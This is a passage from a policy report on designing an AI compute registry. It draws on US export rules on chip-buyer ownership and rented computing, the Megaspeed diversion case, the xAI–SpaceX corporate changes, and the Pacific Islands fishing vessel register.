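Under the rule, an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer has to find out how much. If it can't, a new provision called Red Flag 29 requires it to apply for a licence as though the listed owner were the customer, unless an exception applies. A large minority stake or shared directors don't bring a customer under the rule, but they do require the exporter to investigate further.

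Liability is strict, so an exporter that sells to a company the rule covers commits a violation even if it didn't know who owned the company. The exporter's knowledge affects only the size of the penalty. Exporters therefore have a reason to ask customers who owns them, and customers have a reason to disclose this if they want American goods.

### The cost of tracing owners

Exporters say the duty is too burdensome. The US-China Business Council cites an estimate that the rule covers more than 20,000 Chinese entities. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members make up almost the whole US chip industry, the lists themselves already contained more than 3,000 Entity List parties, 400 military users and 13,000 sanctioned parties. Companies that sell ownership data use different sources and can disagree about the same customer. The association warns that authorities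 in some countries might treat an investigation into a customer's military links as spying.

The National Foreign Trade Council (2025) argues that strict liability could force exporters to recheck customers before every shipment, in case their ownership has changed. It wants the government to publish a watchlist of companies that meet the 50 per cent test. The US-China Business Council asks for a similar list, protection for exporters who have made reasonable enquiries, and a test based on control. A control test would match the risk more closely, but the council's members would probably find it harder to apply because control is less visible than share ownership.

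When the bureau published the rule, it conceded that tracing owners might take more time and money than checking names. But it said exporters should already be doing this to comply with the Treasury's rule, and could buy the analysis from data companies. It also said it might name some affiliates itself. It expected only 245 extra licence applications a year, each taking about half an hour.

That estimate comes to about 120 hours of form-filling. It leaves out the exporters' main complaint, the work of investigating all the customers who turn out not to need a licence. The comparison with the Treasury is stronger, but incomplete. As the Semiconductor Industry Association notes, the Treasury's rule mainly binds Americans, whereas export controls apply to the goods wherever they go. A distributor in Malaysia that resells American chips would also have to trace its customers' owners, and might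 prefer to buy from a supplier elsewhere.

An AI registry could avoid much of this cost because it would cover only a few large groups. Its staff could trace each group's ownership once and publish the result in a single list for chip sellers and cloud providers. The registry would also deal better with unknown buyers, who can escape the Entity List. If only registered companies may buy large amounts of compute, an unknown buyer must first register and disclose its owners. Sellers would still need to watch for hidden affiliates making purchases too small to require registration.

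### The suspension

The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks. According to Mondaq, the US and China reached a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, under which the US suspended the rule and China suspended new export restrictions on rare earth minerals. The bureau's notice, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, after which it was to return automatically.

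On the day the suspension was due to end, the bureau extended it to 10 January 2027 to match a two-month extension of the truce. It did not change the rule and again put off considering the public's comments, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The Treasury's 50 per cent rule has remained in force throughout. According to the National Law Review, the Affiliates Rule will probably remain a bargaining tool whether or not it returns on schedule. Large companies are already updating their contracts in case the rule returns then.

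Six weeks is too short a period to judge whether the rule stopped much evasion, especially since a temporary licence exempted many sales to allied countries and joint ventures then. The suspension shows that another government can care enough about an ownership rule to bargain over it. A company deciding whether to set up subsidiaries might reasonably guess that negotiators will trade such a rule away again. Legislators could make a registry's ownership test more dependable by writing it into a statute, because officials could not then suspend it unless the statute allowed them to.

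### xAI inside SpaceX

Musk's companies show how much the choice of test matters. In March 2025 xAI bought X in a $33 billion share deal, and in January 2026 Tesla, the carmaker Musk also runs, disclosed a $2 billion investment in xAI, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI on 2 February. Nevada records from that time name SpaceX as the managing member of X.AI Holdings, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion*.

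TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) describes the deal as a reverse triangular merger but notes that information about the structure is indirect. In such a merger, the buyer creates a temporary company and merges it into the target, which survives as the buyer's subsidiary with its contracts intact.

Suppose a registry had struck off xAI in March 2026 under a majority test like the bureau's, but without the exemption for American companies. SpaceX would have kept its standing and could have started another AI subsidiary, because the test extends a penalty to a company's subsidiaries but not to its parent. If the registry had struck off SpaceX instead, xAI would have lost its standing as well. Tesla's $2 billion investment was less than 1 per cent of the $250 billion at which the merger valued xAI, so a majority test would not have covered Tesla in either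 case.

A control test would have linked xAI to SpaceX in both directions. It might also have linked them to Tesla, but only if officials decided that Musk controlled all three. Creditors had already faced a similar question because xAI's debt agreements allowed ownership to pass to the principal investor and that investor's affiliates. Matt Woodruff of the research firm CreditSights told reporters that SpaceX would presumably count as an affiliate of Musk. That link helped the group by giving it another reason why lenders could not demand early repayment. Officials could ask companies for such agreements, since a group that has told its lenders that two companies are affiliates would find it hard to deny this to a registry.

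A revenue test would easily have covered xAI after the merger. SpaceX's Starlink internet service has more than 10 million subscribers, who would bring in over $500 million a year even if each paid only $5 a month.

The group's ownership structure doesn't show who its most important computing customer is. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at its Colossus 1 data centre in Tennessee, according to Mint's *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means*. Even if every chip were only an H100, that would be over seven times the number needed for the 100-day run. A registry that assigned compute to its owner would attribute all of it to SpaceX, even though Anthropic was training or running models on it.

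That same week Musk announced that xAI would cease to be a separate company. By July it had taken the name SpaceXAI, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). A new name doesn't by itself change the legal entity, but if xAI were actually dissolved, its entry in a register might refer to a company that no longer existed. Within 16 months the developer had bought a social network, come under a new parent, announced its own dissolution and changed its name, and a register updated only every two years could have missed all four events.

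### Shared standing and re-registration

A registry would have to apply good standing to the whole corporate group, so that a parent couldn't keep its own while a subsidiary took the penalty. Each developer would declare its ultimate parent and every affiliate that owns, rents or buys large amounts of compute. If any company in the group broke the rules, the whole group would lose access to new chips and cloud computing. Some fisheries bodies already consider an owner's other vessels when one vessel breaks the rules.

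This could work even if officials failed to trace some shell companies to their groups. In the invented example used earlier, compliance costs $50 million, officials catch a breach 20 per cent of the time, the shell is worth $100 million and the whole group would lose $2 billion. If officials trace a caught shell to its group with probability t, the expected loss in millions is 0.2 × (2,000t + 100(1 − t)), or 20 + 380t. Defying the registry becomes more expensive than complying once t exceeds about 8 per cent. If compliance cost $300 million, t would have to exceed about 74 per cent.

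Shared standing can also punish people who did nothing wrong, such as the outside partners in a joint venture. The Affiliates Rule lets an affiliate ask for an exclusion if it poses no significant risk of passing goods to its listed owner. The committee that decides these requests can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove or modify an entry. A registry could use a similar procedure and require the affiliate to prove its independence. It could apply the penalty automatically above 50 per cent ownership and hold a hearing when a smaller stake is the basis for claiming control.

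The penalty should also be narrow enough that officials would use it. SpaceX carries out more than half of the world's orbital launches, so few governments would shut down the whole company because its AI unit had filed a false report. But governments might stop it from buying AI chips for six months.

As the Semiconductor Industry Association observes, a company covered only because of its owners may also escape the rules if they sell some shares, whereas a company on the Entity List stays there until officials remove it. For example, a listed owner with 50 per cent could sell 1 per cent to a friend. Exporters are not allowed to supply the company if they know it is still acting as a front, but someone has to discover that first.

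A registry could close most of this gap by requiring a new registration before any change in control takes effect, and whenever a group transfers a large cluster or the weights of a registered model. The new owner would take over any unpaid penalties and suspension along with the assets. A subsidiary that left a suspended group would remain suspended until officials were satisfied that the buyer was independent, so selling 1 per cent of it to a friendly buyer would not lift the suspension.

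## What happened when US chip controls met foreign subsidiaries and rented computing?

US controls on AI chips are the closest thing so far to a working access condition on compute. Since October 2023 they have required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is located. A Chinese group needed a licence to buy the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, for example. But it could rent them from someone else's data centre there, and the US government took three years to write a rule aimed at such rentals.

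### Why renting escaped the controls

Export controls apply when goods, software or technical knowledge leave a country or change hands abroad, but a customer who logs in to a distant data centre receives only the results of a computation. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in January 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity in this way, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

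The October 2023 rule covered chips sent to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. It clearly applied if a Shenzhen company's Malaysian subsidiary ordered its own servers, but much less clearly if an independent Malaysian firm ordered the same servers and rented them to the Shenzhen company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how companies then built data centres in South-East Asia to serve Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips.

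The ownership test could stop subsidiaries from buying chips, but it didn't cover companies that rented computing, because a provider and its customer are linked by a contract rather than ownership.

Officials dealt with the gap only in part. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned suppliers about data centres that trained AI models for companies headquartered in China. It treated such training as a sign of possible military-intelligence use or work on weapons of mass destruction, but did not ban it generally (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). On 31 May 2026 it told exporters to keep seeking licences for sales to companies with parents in China, but did not require data centre operators to stop using chips they already had (BIS, 2026).

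In a letter of 15 November 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, according to MeriTalk. Even if the reports are accurate, they do not by themselves establish a violation, because the bureau's published position at the time was that renting out computing was not an export. The New York Times also reported that a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027 was expected to serve a large Chinese technology company, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Businesses were evidently planning as if renting would stay legal.

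An AI registry that made good standing a condition of buying chips would have the same weakness, because a company that lost its standing could rent compute instead. The condition therefore has to cover using large amounts of compute as well as buying chips.

### Megaspeed, from 2024 to 2026

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, began as a spin-off of a Chinese gaming business. Bloomberg's review of trade records found that it bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, and it reportedly rented much of this to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. If we assume each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, $4.6 billion would buy about 115,000 chips, four times the number needed for the 100-day run described earlier.

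The industry understood the rules to allow renting out those chips in South-East Asia, but sending them to China required a licence. US authorities suspect that Megaspeed may have diverted some there without one. The company denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. By late November 2026 the Justice Department was running a criminal investigation but had not charged Megaspeed.

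The Commerce and Justice departments published their own account of the case in November 2026, which Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out by date:

- In 2024, Commerce opened an investigation after its monitoring of possible chip diversion turned up suspicious activity.
- In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. US agents and Singaporean officers also carried out a check at the company's premises and interviewed its chief executive.
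- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The account does not mention the Entity List, to which Megaspeed was added only on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the site check. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's Office had favoured a listing for months. Commerce, which runs the list, had not, according to Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action*. According to Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes*, Cantwell's letter also referred to reports that Commerce had suspended its administrative investigation in 2025, after the Justice Department asked to take over the case, and that nobody had imposed an interim export ban.

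The delay over Megaspeed was part of a wider pause. Commerce had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) argues that such a pause reduces the list's value because procurement networks keep switching to new intermediaries.

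Delay by officials also raises the cost of complying. In the earlier invented example, complying cost $50 million and the expected loss from defying the registry was $400 million. Suppose that complying also means giving up $20 million a month in business that the company could otherwise do until officials act. After 17 and a half months, it would have given up $350 million, and complying would cost as much as defying, even though the probability of detection and the penalty had not changed.

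### A supplier's private ban

Nvidia acted long before the government did, which suggests that a supplier can enforce controls much faster than an agency can. A supplier can stop selling without publishing a notice, holding a hearing or persuading four other departments, and a company that depends on one supplier cannot buy elsewhere.

The effect of Nvidia's ban is less clear. Chris McGuire, a technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, said Megaspeed kept buying chips afterwards. He also asked whether the ban covered two Megaspeed subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). The government addressed neither point in its account. If the ban named only the parent, it left the subsidiaries uncovered, as an Entity List entry does without the Affiliates Rule.

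A company may also leave its own sales ban unannounced. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told members of Congress on 2 December 2026 that he might not have informed customers in South-East Asia of a decision in October 2025 to block sales, according to a committee's summary of closed-door testimony reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Distributors and server makers can hardly apply a ban they haven't been told about, whereas the Entity List is public.

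A chip maker has the same conflict of interest as a cloud provider that must report its biggest customers. Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client and made a serious effort to prevent chips from being diverted. Nvidia has since formed a committee to oversee its compliance with export controls.

### The listing and its limits

The November listing named Megaspeed and six other companies: Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand). It took effect immediately, with 30 days' grace for shipments already on their way, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The bureau cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. It did not have to prove a past offence to make that judgment.

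Apex is a Singapore-based unit of Alibaba. Eastland and Diaz reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that Alibaba denied diverting restricted chips. Alibaba has also called the listing "erroneous". With the Affiliates Rule suspended, Apex's listing does not cover companies it owns, and a new Megaspeed subsidiary would start out unlisted.

The bureau could name these affiliates only because it had found them, and ownership has been hard to establish even in a case with this much attention. US authorities have been looking into Megaspeed's ownership structure for more than a year. HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞* reports that police in Singapore gave the former chief executive a stern warning after concluding that she had deliberately supplied false information to play down her role in the company. The police did not find enough evidence that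 she had made false statements in buying servers. The Singaporean government said she had been one of the company's main controllers. A registry that relied on companies to declare who controls them would have faced the same problem, with fewer powers than the police to discover a wrong declaration.

McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council under President Biden, also faulted the Megaspeed entries for lacking a provision known as Footnote 4, which extends the restrictions to foreign-made goods that contain American technology or were made with it. Earlier listings of Chinese companies over their access to AI chips included this provision. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, so McGuire argued that the listing would do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from getting them.

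The bureau rejects this. Its spokesperson, Thomas Wackman, said exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely supports the bureau, because a separate rule already brings advanced AI chips under US control anywhere in the world. Now that Megaspeed is listed, officials start from a presumption of refusing a licence. The omission probably matters little for the chips at the centre of the case, though it may leave less powerful foreign-made ones outside the restrictions.

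The listing mainly restricts new purchases, so Megaspeed keeps the machines it already has. Malaysia's trade ministry went further and said it would tell data centres in the country not to host or serve any of the seven companies. Malaysia would then be enforcing the American decision in a way the Entity List alone cannot, by denying the companies premises and services as well as chips.

### The remote-access rule

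On 16 November 2026, a week before the listing, the bureau released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 19 November and took effect that day. Its main provision, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies from certain countries.

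The rule applies to those companies if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. It covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out that the rule does not restrict a Chinese company that rents computing in a Texas data centre, because the chips there have never left the country. The US government could inspect that site or order it to stop much more easily than one in Johor, but it would need another law to do so.

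An H100 counts as 15,832 TPP, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 chips exceed it with 334 chips, or five racks of 72. The threshold is less than half the amount that the rescinded diffusion framework let a customer buy each year without a licence.

The limit applies to the total computing that a data centre supplies to all covered companies. Two Chinese customers renting 400 H100s each would apparently take a site over the limit, though neither would do so alone. Linked data centres count as one if they share resources or workloads, even if only software and an internet connection join them. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by moving half of a customer's chips to a second building.

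But a customer could rent from operators who do not know about one another. It would need 39 data centres to assemble 29,000 H100s in lots of no more than 750. If it connected them for one training run, the rule would presumably treat the sites as linked, but each operator might see only its own small contract. Someone would have to add up all the records to notice, as with split cash deposits.

### How much training the threshold allows

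At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s perform 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, so they would complete about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Reaching 10^26 FLOP at that rate would take more than ten years, and the model would be long out of date by then.

| Size of training run | Where the figure comes from | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Revoked US order's threshold for biological models | 4 days |
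| 10^24 FLOP | Ansari's illustration of a smaller model that samples many answers or reasons at length | 39 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU threshold for systemic risk | Almost 13 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | New York and California thresholds | 10.6 years |

The limit would therefore leave a covered company with far less computing at any one site than a frontier training run needs. It would hardly delay the training of a specialised biological model, and a company could also use 750 chips to run a model that someone else had trained. A registry meant to cover these uses would need a lower limit or a different test.

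The bureau has also reinterpreted its 2023 rule, which has no minimum size. It now says the words "for an entity" always covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than half the computing. If a Beijing company rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s, it is below the new threshold, but the 2023 rule applies because it has more than half the computing. If it rents 1,000 of 10,000, only the new test applies.

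The bureau has told companies to report themselves if they broke the older requirement. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) calls this an expansive "clarification", and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks the idea that the prohibition had existed all along. The bureau's opinions of 2009 and 2014 gave companies some reason to think it had not. A registry will find it easier to punish evasion if its first rules explicitly cover renting.

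### Checks on the customer's customers

For an AI registry, the most useful part of the rule is how it treats missing information. A supplier must obtain details of the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give them to the bureau. Those checks should show whether people or companies from the covered countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

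Under the presumption, a data centre that keeps its customers secret, as many in Malaysia have promised to do, may be unable to get more chips, even if the bureau has not found the hidden customer. The operator has to decide whether secrecy is worth that risk.

Asking who controls a company also strengthens the ultimate-parent test. The bureau wants to prevent companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", and Holland & Knight reads the bureau's note on customer checks as requiring suppliers to look at control as well as share ownership. A company like Manus would still be hard to classify, and a supplier that asked only for its head office address would not notice the problem.

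A Chinese company also cannot avoid the rule by having someone else do the training. The rule applies to computing for a customer from an uncovered country if that customer trains models for a covered company or supplies models to one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this requires checks on customers further from the original sale. A chip maker may have to ask a server company, which asks a data centre, which asks an AI start-up whom it is working for.

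Each of them could pass on a false answer. The presumption applies to a data centre that fails to answer, but a supplier with no reason for suspicion might accept a complete and plausible list of invented customers. "Knowledge" in the regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot safely ignore obvious warning signs, but much still depends on its judgment. Power records, usage data and inspections could test the answers, but section 744.24 relies mostly on documents.

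The duty continues after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys 5,000 H100s for local banks and later rents 2,000 to a Chinese developer. The bureau treats this change of use as a new transfer, even though no machine has moved, so the operator needs authorisation. When suppliers ship chips without a licence, they must warn recipients of this requirement, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Data centres run by US-headquartered companies are not exempt. The one notable exception covers computing used only by commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products to shoppers, and a supplier must report to the bureau to use this exception.

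### Five countries and a monthly report

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever their purpose. The bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. It will judge applications case by case, considering how well the country's export controls work and how closely its officials cooperate with the bureau.

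Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States do not need this licence, provided that monthly reports reach the bureau. The supplier files them, not the recipient. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what each report must contain:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
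- the product, its export classification and its TPP
- the quantity and date.

These reports could supply much of what a compute registry needs. Officials would get new figures every month and could add up a group's purchases across its subsidiaries, because each entry names the ultimate parent. But the reports describe only the sale, so they would not show that a buyer had later rented the chips to someone else. They also need not include serial numbers.

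The exemption also depends on the buyer's nationality, not its conduct. A US cloud company with a poor compliance record needs only a report to import chips into Malaysia, while a careful Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence. The US company would still need a licence under section 744.24, like anyone else, to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer.

Host governments have their own reasons to cooperate. Licences for companies in their territory depend partly on that cooperation, and if a country tolerates evasion, the bureau could respond with measures including import restrictions and Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This threat may help explain why Malaysia, which has a large data centre industry to protect, acted so quickly against the seven listed companies.

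### The February deadline

Data centres that were already providing a "significant" volume of computing to covered companies before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one after that, future exports to them may be restricted. The rule does not define "significant", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it probably means more than 12 million TPP.

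Nobody yet knows how many operators will apply, how many will drop their Chinese customers and how many will do neither. The bureau could also approve so many applications that the rule restricts little. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has already replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chip sales to China itself. Even a sharp fall in declared rentals would be ambiguous, since customers might have moved to US data centres, split their contracts or started using Chinese chips.

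It is unclear whether the agency that must enforce the rule supports it. In its announcement, the bureau described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Megaspeed's listing was pending for months under these same circumstances.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The bureau had previously asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority to control rented computing, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore questions whether existing law lets the bureau impose every part of the rule. A court that accepted this objection might still let the bureau refuse chips to a data centre because of whom the centre serves. The bureau's claim over chips already installed abroad would be harder to defend,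 because only the result of the computation is transferred.

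## How does the Pacific Islands register of fishing vessels work?

Pacific governments have applied an access condition to fishing vessels since the early 1980s, while the US rules on chips and rented computing are too new to show how such a condition works over decades. The Pacific Islands Forum Fisheries Agency (FFA) keeps a register of vessels for its 17 members, and no member may license a foreign fishing vessel that is not in good standing on it. A vessel that breaks the rules in one country's waters can therefore lose access to the waters of all 17. Registered vessels also report their positions automatically, so officials do not have to rely on operators to say where a vessel has been.

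### Small states and foreign fleets

Apart from Australia and New Zealand, the members are Pacific islands, most with small populations. Each controls fishing in an exclusive economic zone that can extend 200 nautical miles from its coast. In its monitoring strategy for 2024 to 2029, FFA (2024) describes these zones as very large and the resources for policing them as limited. Tuna provides most government revenue in many member countries. Many of the vessels that catch it come from China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the US.

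An island government may struggle to collect a fine from a shipowner across the Pacific, but it can refuse to let the vessel fish in its waters, and the owner cannot move the fishing ground. In 2017–19, purse seiners, which encircle whole schools of tuna with a net, fished for an average of 42,176 days a year in members' zones and 7,503 days on the high seas, which belong to no country (Souter, Lowe and colleagues, 2021, *The Quantification of Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated (IUU) Fishing in the Pacific*). Exclusion from members' zones would thus have closed the waters where they did about 85 per cent of that fishing. Longliners, which trail long lines of baited hooks, spend much more of their time on the high seas, so members can close off less of their fishing.

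In the earlier model, q was the share of what a company wants that members can still deny it after it leaves. For the Pacific Islands register, q is high for purse seiners and lower for longliners.

Governments created the agency under a 1979 convention and set up the register a few years later, well before satellites tracked fishing vessels. A country can refuse a licence without using a patrol boat, so the sanction suited countries that had few of them.

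### How a vessel gets good standing

The current rules are in FFA's *The Harmonised Minimum Terms and Conditions for Access by Fishing Vessels* (2022). Members can impose stricter terms than these. To register a vessel, its operator must:

- submit an application form and pay a fee, which covers administration only
- give the vessel's permanent number from the International Maritime Organization (IMO) if it measures 100 gross tons or more, or if it already has one
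- provide a certificate of liability insurance and, where applicable, permission to fish from the flag state, the country in which the ship is registered
- fit an approved transmitter and have it working, because the agency grants registration only once it is receiving the vessel's automatic position reports.

The agency rejects any vessel that appears on the blacklists of other fishing bodies. To get a licence, the vessel must also be on the record kept by the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, which manages tuna across a wider area that includes the high seas. Registration lasts at most a year, and the operator must immediately report any change to the registered information.

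Even when a vessel has good standing, its operator needs a licence from each country before fishing there. The operator also needs an agent who lives in a member country and can receive and answer legal papers. Anything sent to the agent counts as having reached the operator, so the operator cannot delay a case by claiming that a letter never arrived. The EU's authorised representative for AI has a similar role.

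According to FFA's *Vessel Monitoring System & Vessel Register*, the transmitter is part of the vessel monitoring system (VMS), which tracks a vessel's position, speed and direction and is open to all members. The transmitter must stay on while the licence is valid. If it fails, the operator must report the vessel's position every four hours. If that is impossible, the captain must stow the fishing gear and go straight to port. An AI registry could similarly require a data centre to pause its large jobs when its monitoring equipment stopped reporting.

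Officials cannot determine a vessel's catch from position data, so the terms also require other records. Operators fill in daily catch logs and send a report every Wednesday and whenever a vessel enters or leaves a member's zone. Every purse seiner must carry an observer, while longline operators must ensure observer coverage of at least 5 per cent. The operator pays for the observer's travel, wages and insurance.

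Some duties apply outside members' waters. For example, catch logs cover fishing on the high seas, and foreign vessels may not fish in a pocket of ocean enclosed by the zones of the Cook Islands, French Polynesia and Kiribati. The members do not own that pocket, but they can require vessels to stay out of it as a condition of fishing in the waters they do control. Countries running an AI registry could use the same method to make a company report its clusters in countries that had not joined.

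### Suspension and withdrawal

A vessel can lose good standing in two ways.

| | Suspension | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Reasonable grounds to believe the operator broke the terms of access, for example by misreporting the catch, tampering with the transmitter or obstructing an observer | The operator has not complied with a judgment for a serious offence; there is evidence of a serious offence but no way to hold a trial; the operator uses banned gear after a warning; or the vessel is on a blacklist |
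| Support needed | A documented request from one member | Endorsement by at least three members, with none dissenting |
| Notice | 14 days | At least 14 days after the agency announces the endorsements |
| Way back | Corrective action that satisfies the member that made the request | Settlement of all outstanding requests, approval by at least three members with none dissenting, and a new registration |

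A member requesting suspension or withdrawal should send its evidence, any reply from the operator and a record of its own efforts to resolve the matter. It must also investigate fully before requesting withdrawal. A suspension that lasts 12 months automatically becomes a withdrawal.

Suppose a longliner disables its transmitter in Fiji's waters, and Fiji asks for a suspension. Two weeks after the agency notifies the operator, the vessel loses its good standing, and no member may let it hold a licence. If the operator does what Fiji requires within a few months, the vessel can register again and return to fishing. If the dispute lasts a year, at least three members must also approve the vessel's return, and any one of them can block it.

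### What a single veto does

The veto looks like a serious weakness. A fleet that pays a large share of one country's licence fees could ask that country to object to a withdrawal. Even without such pressure, an objection would be likely because there are so many members. If each of the 16 other members had an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting, a request would go through unopposed only 44 per cent of the time.

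However, a member that objects must give its reasons in writing and then consult the member that made the request about whether to go ahead. The terms do not cover what happens if they cannot agree.

The veto also matters less than it first appears because it does not apply to suspension. One member can have a vessel suspended from all 17 zones, wait 12 months and obtain a withdrawal without anyone else's vote. After that, any member can veto the vessel's return. Operators therefore have good reason to settle within the first year, while they need to satisfy only the country that accused them.

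This gives a single government a lot of power over its neighbours' income. Its request can stop a vessel from fishing in 16 other zones on reasonable suspicion, and the terms provide no appeal. A government may hesitate to use this power if it expects other members to use it against the fleets that pay that government fees. An AI registry would probably need a quick appeal process, since suspending a leading developer would affect far more people than suspending a fishing boat.

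### The vessel and its operator

A vessel holds good standing, but three of the four grounds for withdrawing it concern the vessel's operator. The terms define an operator as anyone in charge of, directing or controlling a vessel, including its owner, charterer and captain.

Suppose a company owns ten longliners and a court convicts it of a serious offence involving one of them. If the company does not pay the fine, the wording seems to allow members to withdraw good standing from all ten, because they have the same operator. But the procedure covers requests about "a vessel", and no rule suspends a fleet automatically. If the court convicted only the captain, the other nine vessels would probably keep their good standing.

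Attaching good standing to the vessel makes it harder to escape a penalty by selling. If members have withdrawn a vessel's good standing, a buyer cannot get it restored until someone settles the outstanding claims. Buyers can check a vessel's standing in advance because the register is online and searchable (Blaha, *The FFA register of vessels of "good standing" is online*). A registry could attach unpaid penalties to an AI company's computers in the same way, but the company could still move its staff and its model to a new firm and leave the computers behind.

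Officials may also find it hard to tell which vessels share an owner. The 25 items of information required at minimum for a foreign vessel's licence include the licence holder's name and address, but not the beneficial owner. The good-standing requirement also exempts a member's domestic fleet when it fishes in that member's waters. The terms don't define a domestic fleet, so a foreign company might be able to avoid the requirement by basing its vessel locally, depending on the country's law.

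### How often members use the sanction

There seems to be no public count of suspensions or withdrawals, which makes it hard to judge how well the threat of them works. Sanctions could be rare because operators obey the rules or because governments do not ask for them. Souter, Harris and colleagues (2016) reported in *Towards the Quantification of Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated (IUU) Fishing* that nobody had updated the agency's internal database of prosecutions and violations since around 2009.

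Some members may lack the staff to put a case together. *Safeguarding the Stocks* (Souter, McDonald and colleagues, 2009) reviewed how the island members applied their fisheries rules and found that some were setting global benchmarks while others struggled because of weak institutions and too little capacity. A struggling member could still refuse a licence to a vessel that someone else had accused, but it would find it much harder to gather the evidence for its own request.

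The closest thing to a documented settlement concerns a different list. In December 2009, governments at the annual meeting of the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission considered adding seven vessels to the commission's blacklist. They dropped the idea after China and Taiwan promised to ensure that the vessels were on its register, according to RNZ's *FFA makes gains in registration of fishing vessels* (2009). The commission did blacklist an eighth vessel, which had escaped from Marshall Islands waters.

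Under the 2022 terms, a blacklisted vessel can also lose its FFA good standing, so a similar threat today would put a vessel's access to the same fishing grounds at risk. The 2009 case suggests that the threat of exclusion can persuade a vessel's home government to act. But registering seven vessels costs little, so the case does not show whether the same threat would make an operator give up a profitable practice.

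### Two estimates of illegal fishing

The consultancy MRAG Asia Pacific has twice estimated the amount of illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing in the region's tuna fisheries. The term includes fishing without a licence, false catch reports and breaches of licence conditions.

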